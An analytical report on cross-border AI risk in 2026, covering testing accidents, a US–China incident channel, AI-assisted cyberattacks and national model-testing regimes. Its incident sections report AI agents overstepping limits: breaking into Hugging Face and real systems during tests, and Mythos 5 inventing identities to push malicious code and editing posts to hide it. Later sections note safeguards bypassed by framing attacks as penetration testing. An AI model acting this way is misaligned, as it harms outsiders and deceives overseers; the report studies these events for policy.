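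Lost trust is harder to measure. Fable 5's customers learned that an American official could switch off a product they relied on in an afternoon. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a misjudgement, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But whatever the motive, a European hospital planning for the next five years has to consider that there could be another order.

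Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate how many engineers the ban affected. They say that it locked most American laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. But the order did not apply to the many people born abroad who have since become citizens or permanent residents. It barred an unknown number of others from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June.

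The order could also discourage cooperation on testing, which could matter more for international assessment. The order began when a tester found a weakness and told the government, and the Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may offer less cooperation of this kind if it leads to recalls. The problem would be worse for a testing body in another country, which can't offer a company anything in return and may not learn of a weakness until a more powerful government has already acted.

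Anthropic still restricts access to the strongest versions of Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. ENISA did not have 5.1 when it began testing Mythos 5 in September. According to an insider quoted by Techzine, AISI did not have it either.

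## Accidents during testing and the US–China warning channel

Restricting who can use a model does not limit what the model can reach during testing. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) attacked outsiders during hacking tests at OpenAI and AISI. Both testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have published little about how this will work.

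### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it never intended to release. The company was running ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the research models caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

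The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets. People all over the world download those files, so tampering could have spread the damage to many countries. The agents also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI cloud company. OpenAI (2026) added, in a statement it updated during the investigation, that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

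In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected them within days, reported the intrusion to the police and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

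The public therefore learned the source ten days after the break-in:

delay = time to notice + time to find the connection + time to announce = 8 + 1 + 1 days.

Faster reporting could have saved only a day or so, because for most of that time OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company made that estimate after studying the incident closely, so the estimate may overstate how well the system would handle an unfamiliar incident.

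A less well-known accident crossed a border more directly. In June, during training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

### Mythos 5 in AISI's test

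AISI's accident happened between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was comparing two simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach real people without breaking out of anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent real people files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious programs. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several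 cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others the agents had targeted. It told the public a week later, on 4 August. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

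By these figures, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond their instructions. But some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

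On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which its models got into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In one, Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company but broke into the website of a real one with the same name, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers everywhere download Python software. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident. It used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

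### Risk from models that nobody outside has seen

At Hugging Face, no outsider had used the research model, and no one had stolen it. For a model that can act on its own, access also has to include the computers and people it can reach.

The accidents also affect how much time outsiders have to prepare. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, everyone learned that such a model existed, and banks without access could at least speed up their repairs. OpenAI's research model had been in training since about May, but outsiders first heard of it ten days after it had broken into a company's servers. Neither foreign governments nor the public could have prepared for it before then.

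Testing the finished product would not have filled this gap. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, first in the test set-up and then with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. With the ChatGPT additions, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower. A foreign testing body that examined only ChatGPT would see a far safer system than the one running inside the company.

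A handful of accidents under unusual conditions can't show how common the danger is, but other tests suggest that the behaviour behind them is widespread. AISI says on its blog that it found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks took place in simulations, which are a safer way to look for this behaviour. AISI published the GPT-6 Astra result on 28 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI released the model.

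Without such tests, dangerous capabilities would be discovered only after release. OpenAI and AISI have tightened the tests instead of ending them. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI is adding live monitoring and requires its testers to justify internet access. Still, every test with safeguards off carries some risk to outsiders, and that risk grows if a dozen countries repeat the same dangerous test separately. Countries that trusted one another's results could run fewer of these tests.

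### How a Chinese model helped the investigation

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the agents from which to reconstruct the attack. Commercial American models refused the material because it contained real attack commands, so staff ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords and attack data on the company's systems, which would have been an advantage even if the American models had accepted the material.

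Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 only a month before. Without it, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker open-weight model or do more of the analysis by hand. This is good evidence that the spread of a capable model across borders can help defenders, since a Chinese model helped a company that an American model had attacked. Restricting open weights would not have prevented the attack, because the attacking model was unreleased.

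Although Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, it said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for vetted defenders. A hospital that has not joined such a programme could face the same refusals during an attack.

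### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. When they met again in Washington in late September, they also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared this channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

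The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House said the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet "by November", and would set up a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", said it would next meet "in November" and referred to "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it.

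The names matter because the governments have not defined an incident. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an official could read the American text as covering no existing model. The Chinese wording avoids this problem but is so broad that it could cover a faulty chatbot.

China's statement on the summit was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the attention to working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable.

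Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave a fuller account on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, and he said they would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention exchanging testing methods. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

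### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is less clear whether officials held the AI dialogue session that both governments had promised for that month.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the scope once as "any military decisions" and once as "major military actions". The difference is large because armed forces already use software in thousands of minor decisions.

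The account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, is vaguer (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions no military agreement, though it says the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations in general.

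BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a larger result, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua used the phrase "minimum guardrails". At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or says that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

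### What a working channel would need

Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to report an incident and no common understanding of how to respond, and that one side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. EconoTimes, which summarises his article, reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The table compares what they have announced with one workable design.

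| Requirement | A workable version | Announced by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for reporting | a model acts without permission on outside systems, and the other country could suffer harm or suspect an attack | "serious incidents", with no definition |
| Named staff | officials on duty day and night, with engineers on call | no office or officials named |
| Deadline | 24 hours after a government learns of the incident, even if the cause is still uncertain | prompt notice, with no number of hours |
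| Protection for sensitive details | times, affected systems and signs of intrusion, but not the method of attack or the model's design | no published terms |
| Duty to respond | acknowledge within hours, check for damage and report back | no published terms |

The threshold for reporting is hard to set. If governments had to report every strange action by an agent, important alerts would get lost among trivial ones. If they waited for proven damage, AISI's accident would not have counted, although malicious code in a popular open-source project could have reached computers in both countries. A rule based on what the agent tried to do would have covered the accident.

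The deadline's usefulness also depends on how soon a company notices the accident and tells its own government. If OpenAI had told Washington on 20 July, when it found the connection, a 24-hour deadline would have meant a warning by 21 July, the same day the company went public. If good monitoring had raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, the same deadline could have brought a warning in time to prevent it. The channel therefore needs monitoring inside companies and a rule that they report what they find.

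An agent may have used a software flaw that nobody has repaired. Describing the flaw to a rival government would give that government a way to attack anyone who uses the software. But if the sender reports only that something has happened, the recipient has nothing to look for. Sharing the times of the activity and the network addresses it came from would help defenders search their own records without revealing how the attack worked. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with small exchanges of this kind of technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder them.

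### Is a channel useful without trust?

Governments that trust each other have less need for a hotline. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. The Soviet leaders had no reason to trust Johnson in general, but his message gave them an innocent explanation for flights they could see.

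An AI accident could need the same kind of explanation. Suppose an American agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. To the company's staff, it would look like an attack by a foreign state. A message saying that it was an accident might be a lie, but it can still be informative if accidents produce such messages more often than attacks do. By Bayes' rule,

P(accident | message) = a·m / [a·m + (1 − a)·f].

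Here *a* is the share of such intrusions that are accidents, *m* is the chance that a government reports a real accident, and *f* is the chance that it sends a false message to cover an attack. Suppose *a* is 10%, *m* is 80%, and *f* is 20%. A message then raises the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 10% to 31%. If the message has to list the times and the affected systems, an attacker who sends it reveals much of the operation. If this requirement cuts *f* to 5%, the probability rises to 64%, so a required format can partly substitute for trust.

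Relying on the channel could also be dangerous, because a government would become more suspicious of every unreported intrusion. With those last figures, the probability that an intrusion was an accident falls from 10% to about 2% if no message arrives. Each side would have to remember that silence may mean the other government doesn't know about the accident. In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice what its agents were doing, and Washington could not have reported an accident that the company had missed.

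There are good reasons to expect the channel to stay unused. An alert about an unreleased model would reveal to a rival that the model exists and what it can do. It would also embarrass the government that sent it and could expose the developer to lawsuits. Relations are poor enough for officials to expect the other side to exploit an admission. When Bessent described the November agreement, he also said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Crisis lines have failed for similar reasons before. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary.

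A private warning could reach Chinese officials earlier than public disclosure, and a government might send one about an accident that it would never publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published accounts of their accidents, which Chinese officials could read without the channel. But AISI waited a week to publish, and OpenAI could announce its role only after it had found the connection.

The case for creating the channel is stronger than the case that officials will use it. The channel costs very little compared with the value of even a small chance of preventing a retaliatory attack, and it need not require either country to disclose anything about its models in normal times. Whether officials will use it depends on habits they can build beforehand. Operators of the Cold War hotline exchanged test messages every hour, so both sides knew the line worked and somebody was reading. Regular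 drills with invented AI incidents would provide the same assurance and expose disagreements about the threshold before a real accident did.

Even a channel that worked perfectly would reach only the US and Chinese governments. Australia is not part of it, though an OpenAI model entered the Australian statistics service. In July, the British government was the first to know what Mythos 5 had done, and neither the US nor China would have had anything to report until Britain told them.

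## The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, people deliberately used AI agents to break into banks, companies and government bodies, often in countries that had built none of the models involved. The agents in July's accidents, by contrast, were being tested, and nobody had told them to attack outsiders.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the problem on 24 November in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks" with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such a framework takes a goal in plain language, prompts an AI model for the next step, runs ordinary hacking tools and feeds the results back to the model. The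 resellers sell access to closed models without the developers' permission. Some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders access they could use later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

ARTEX, which a Chinese developer released for free in the summer, is the framework that worries investigators most. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, warns that ARTEX lets people with little expertise attack several targets at once. Some intruders gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target. Martin adds that ARTEX was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission.

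On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the White House's preferred name for AI. The notice describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It doesn't give the number of victims, in total or by country.

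### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published much better figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The counts below come from the Commission's summary of leaks through unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than a million people |
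|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

From April to June, companies filed 514 reports, or 5.6 a day. The October rate was about nine times that, and five times September's. Companies also reported more leaks affecting over a million people in those 16 days than in the previous six months. The numbers of people affected by each leak since April add up to about 260 million, more than twice Japan's population, because the same person can be counted in several leaks.

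However, one attack can produce many reports. When a contractor handles data for another company, both may report the same leak. If someone broke into a cloud provider that stored personal data for 200 companies, the regulator could receive 201 reports. Three such attacks would account for 603 of the 830. But duplicates would have to be extremely common in October to explain the whole increase. If half of that month's reports were duplicates and none of the spring's were, the October rate would still be more than four times the spring rate.

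Companies may also have become quicker to report. The law covers suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and news of attacks elsewhere could have prompted companies to check their own systems. In October, 24% of reports omitted the number of people affected, compared with 6% in the spring. This could be because companies were reporting sooner and on weaker evidence, or because the attacks were harder to investigate. On the other hand, the figures exclude some of the most important targets, such as government bodies and the finance and telecommunications industries, which report through other channels.

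The figures also don't show how many of the attackers used AI. At the spring rate, there would have been about 90 reports in 16 days, so the other 740 or so need another explanation. AI-assisted attacks, duplicates and quicker reporting could all have contributed, but nobody has published an estimate of each one's share. *Double Trouble* says only that AI tools probably helped in many of the breaches.

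On 26 October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said that attackers might be using AI to study and break into their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). By 5 November, it considered this highly likely, according to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026). It is therefore reasonable to believe that AI contributed to the rise, but not that all 830 reports were of AI attacks.

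### The South Korean bank attacks

Researchers have documented one campaign well enough to trace most of its route across borders. Between late September and early October, someone broke into several South Korean financial institutions. The attacks targeted at least nine banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The FBI says they exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

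The American security firm CrowdStrike found the attacker's files in directories that anyone on the internet could open. The files included ARTEX settings and records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Personal details in them pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). An attacker can use somebody else's details, so this is only a lead. South Korean police were still trying to establish whether one person or an organised group was responsible, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

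ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users have to connect one. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that this attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, probably through a reseller. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and with Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI.

| Link | Where the evidence points | What remains unknown |
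|---|---|---|
| Attacker | China | the person's identity, and whether others took part |
| Framework | China (ARTEX) | which copy or version the attacker used |
| Models | China (DeepSeek and GLM), United States (Grok) | which steps each model made possible |
| Computing | a reseller, and possibly servers in Hong Kong | the country where the models ran |
| Victims | South Korea | the full number, and who now has the data |

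The computing is the hardest link to trace. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists "Hong Kong cyberattack infrastructure" as a keyword, but a server that sends an attack may be far from the one that runs the model. A reseller can also pass requests to computers in another country without telling the customer. The FBI cautions in its December notice that cloud companies reassign internet addresses, so an address that an attacker used in October may belong to an innocent customer by December.

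The attacker's motive is uncertain. The FBI calls the campaign financially motivated, but Bot Mutiny reports that the attacker's records contained no specific plan to make money.

### Which model was responsible?

News reports said that the attacker had used "Claude agents", but this doesn't show that Anthropic's model carried out part of the attack, because Claude Code can run with other companies' models. CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in the sessions it described. Bot Mutiny points out that the published account doesn't say which model powered the other sessions. An assessor who relied on the name of the tool could blame the wrong company and country.

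Victims usually have less evidence than CrowdStrike had. The FBI lists signs of an AI agent in network records, such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic, although an attacker can change that. These signs can reveal that an attacker used an agent, and perhaps which framework, but not which model the agent used.

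Even when investigators know which model an attacker used, they still have to work out what would have happened without it. The FBI found Chinese models most often in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash models above all. It attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The attacker in the Korean case already had GLM-5.3 and Grok at hand and could have switched to either if DeepSeek's model had refused, so removing one model would probably have prevented little harm. If every cheap model had refused, the attacker would have needed more money, more skill or a way around the refusals.

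The developer of the ARTEX framework withdrew it from GitHub on 8 October and said it was meant for authorised testing, but other people already had copies. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, though the count doesn't show how many belonged to criminals.

The cases that researchers can reconstruct are also unlikely to be typical. CybersecAsia reports that the attacker's automation helped reveal an earlier campaign that repeatedly targeted a Malaysian government body. The attacker in the Korean case left files publicly accessible. Investigators learn most from careless attackers, and more careful ones may use different models.

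The widely reported figure of 2,250 also needs caution, because it may count attempted sign-ins rather than break-ins. In the version of the FBI's November alert that gives the higher estimate of damage, an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells software to IT suppliers, "enabled access to" more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The text reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins", which may do no harm.

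### Why the same capability does unequal damage

Suppose criminals use the same framework and model against 200 hospitals in each of two countries. In the first country, 5% of the hospitals have a weakness that the agent can exploit, and night staff cut off an intruder within two hours. In the second, 20% have such a weakness, and nobody reads the alerts until morning. The agent breaks into ten hospitals in the first country and 40 in the second. If it needs three hours to gain full control of a hospital, it controls none of the ten in the first country, but all 40 in the second for most of the night.

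The gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations may be growing. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A large bank can test and install those updates with a dedicated team, but a hospital with one technician, or with old equipment that its supplier no longer updates, falls further behind each month. Attackers can then use the published fixes to find the flaws that the hospital has not patched.

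Response teams matter because the NCSC says the present frameworks' traffic is easy to detect, which helps only where somebody is watching and has the authority to act. Rich countries can fail at this too. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports that, according to experts, slow decisions inside Japanese organisations were letting damage spread. The FBI recommends letting computers revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This could help a country with few specialists if its organisations can afford equipment that supports it.

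Access to defensive AI is also uneven, and companies' choices about whom to admit are only one cause. Lee reports that South Korean authorities are considering loosening rules that separate banks' networks so that the banks can use AI more in their defence. Cheap models are as available to defenders as to attackers, and a clinic could use one to test its own website, but somebody would then have to fix the flaws it finds. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

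Japan's breach figures can't be used to test whether access to Mythos helps. The country's government and several financial institutions received the model in June, but the figures exclude government bodies and financial companies, and most of the businesses they include never had access.

Language probably mattered less in these break-ins than it does in fraud. A scammer has to persuade victims in a language they understand, so weak safeguards in Swahili particularly endanger Swahili speakers. A hacker can instruct an AI agent in any language and attack a country where nobody speaks it, so safeguards that fail in one language expose people everywhere to hacking. The FBI's account suggests that attackers could often get past safeguards just by calling their work penetration testing.

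These attacks are consistent with the United Nations panel's finding that poorer countries are less able to resist misuse and recover from it. But the documented victims of the autumn are mostly in rich places such as Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Attackers may prefer richer targets, but rich countries are also better at detecting and reporting attacks. Most of the countries that the World Internet Conference reviewed lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so a low count from one of them is almost no evidence of how much damage it has suffered. Comparing countries would require the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and how long recovery took, and neither the FBI nor the Japanese regulator has published these figures.

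### Would ordinary security have been enough?

The NCSC gives considerable support to the view that the danger from AI models is overstated. It writes that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the hacking tools the agents use give a typical attacker nothing new. In its view, good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Horne also says that AI has not produced new ways to attack. Anyone who accepts this could reasonably conclude that a government should fund updates, passwords and response teams before it funds any testing of models.

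That is good advice for organisations that might be attacked, but it doesn't explain why attacks rose. Many of the weaknesses had existed for years, but the NCSC itself says that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of exploiting them changed. An attempt costs $85 with an Opus model, based on AISI's price for a run on its simulated network, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. If both models succeeded once in a hundred attempts, each success would cost $8,500 with the Opus model and $119 with V4-Pro. Small clinics that were never worth attacking before would then become profitable targets, without the attacker having learned anything new.

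The British evidence for a rise in harm is also recent. When Horne spoke on 3 November, officials said that companies were finding many more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described the marked rise since September. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones, but the agency published no counts that would allow this to be checked.

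The hardest test a model can pass is a poor guide to the damage it will do in attacks like these. The attackers most often chose a cheap model that followed their instructions. It would be more useful to know how much a break-in costs when the model runs inside a framework like ARTEX, and whether the model refuses. Defenders could already have learned from CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 not to rely on refusals. But they would still have had to fix their systems, and a country with little money would have gained more this autumn from basic security than from its own laboratory for testing models.

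The balance could change as models improve. OpenAI's models solved AISI's hardest network, which had no deliberately planted flaw. This suggests that future attackers may depend less on the neglected weaknesses that attackers exploited this autumn. After that result, on 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

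## National and regional assessments: the United States, Britain, China and the European Union

The United States, Britain and China have public or state-backed bodies that test frontier models themselves. The European Union leaves most of the testing to developers and gives its regulators the power to check that testing. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026.

| | Who tests | Access to models | Power over a release | Threshold | What the public sees |
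|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) | voluntary for closed models, downloads for open ones | none under the review itself, but officials have used export controls | secret, based on hacking ability | CAISI's reports up to July 2026 |
| Britain | AISI | agreements with developers, downloads for open models | none | none that triggers action | detailed reports, in 2026 mostly on hacking |
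| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and others | public services and downloads | none for these bodies, but the internet regulator controls public services | yellow and red lines | research papers and a monitoring website |
| European Union | developers and outside evaluators, with checks by the AI Office | regulators can demand it | fines, restriction, withdrawal | 10²⁵ operations or high-impact capabilities | summaries, in some cases |

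### The American review process

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In October 2026, the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's mission statement for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The centre also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in the systems of "adversaries". It expanded its agreements with developers in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

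The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a separate, classified process. A developer can ask the government whether a model in training is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, decides using secret tests of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

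The White House completed the detailed rules in August but had not published them by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that the rules explicitly exempt open models once they are released, and that compliance depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. The process therefore does not cover DeepSeek's Flash series, the models that investigators found most often in attackers' copies of ARTEX.

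The review may be less voluntary for American companies than it looks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the executive order. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it did not launch the model broadly until officials approved it in July. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to secret rules that nobody can appeal, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

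Secrecy also makes the technical work harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) observes that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can notice a mistake. The Federation suggests bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. This would take some time, but it would let a second group of specialists look for errors while keeping the test questions secret.

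*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart.

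In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

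### CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is among its last reports before it stopped publishing. Z.AI released the model's weights on 16 June. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.AI's market value on 17 July, so it came out at least a month after the weights.

CAISI didn't need Z.AI's permission because it could download the weights. It ran them on servers it rented and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores. The table gives the percentage scores on five of CAISI's nine capability tests.

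| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics contest) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

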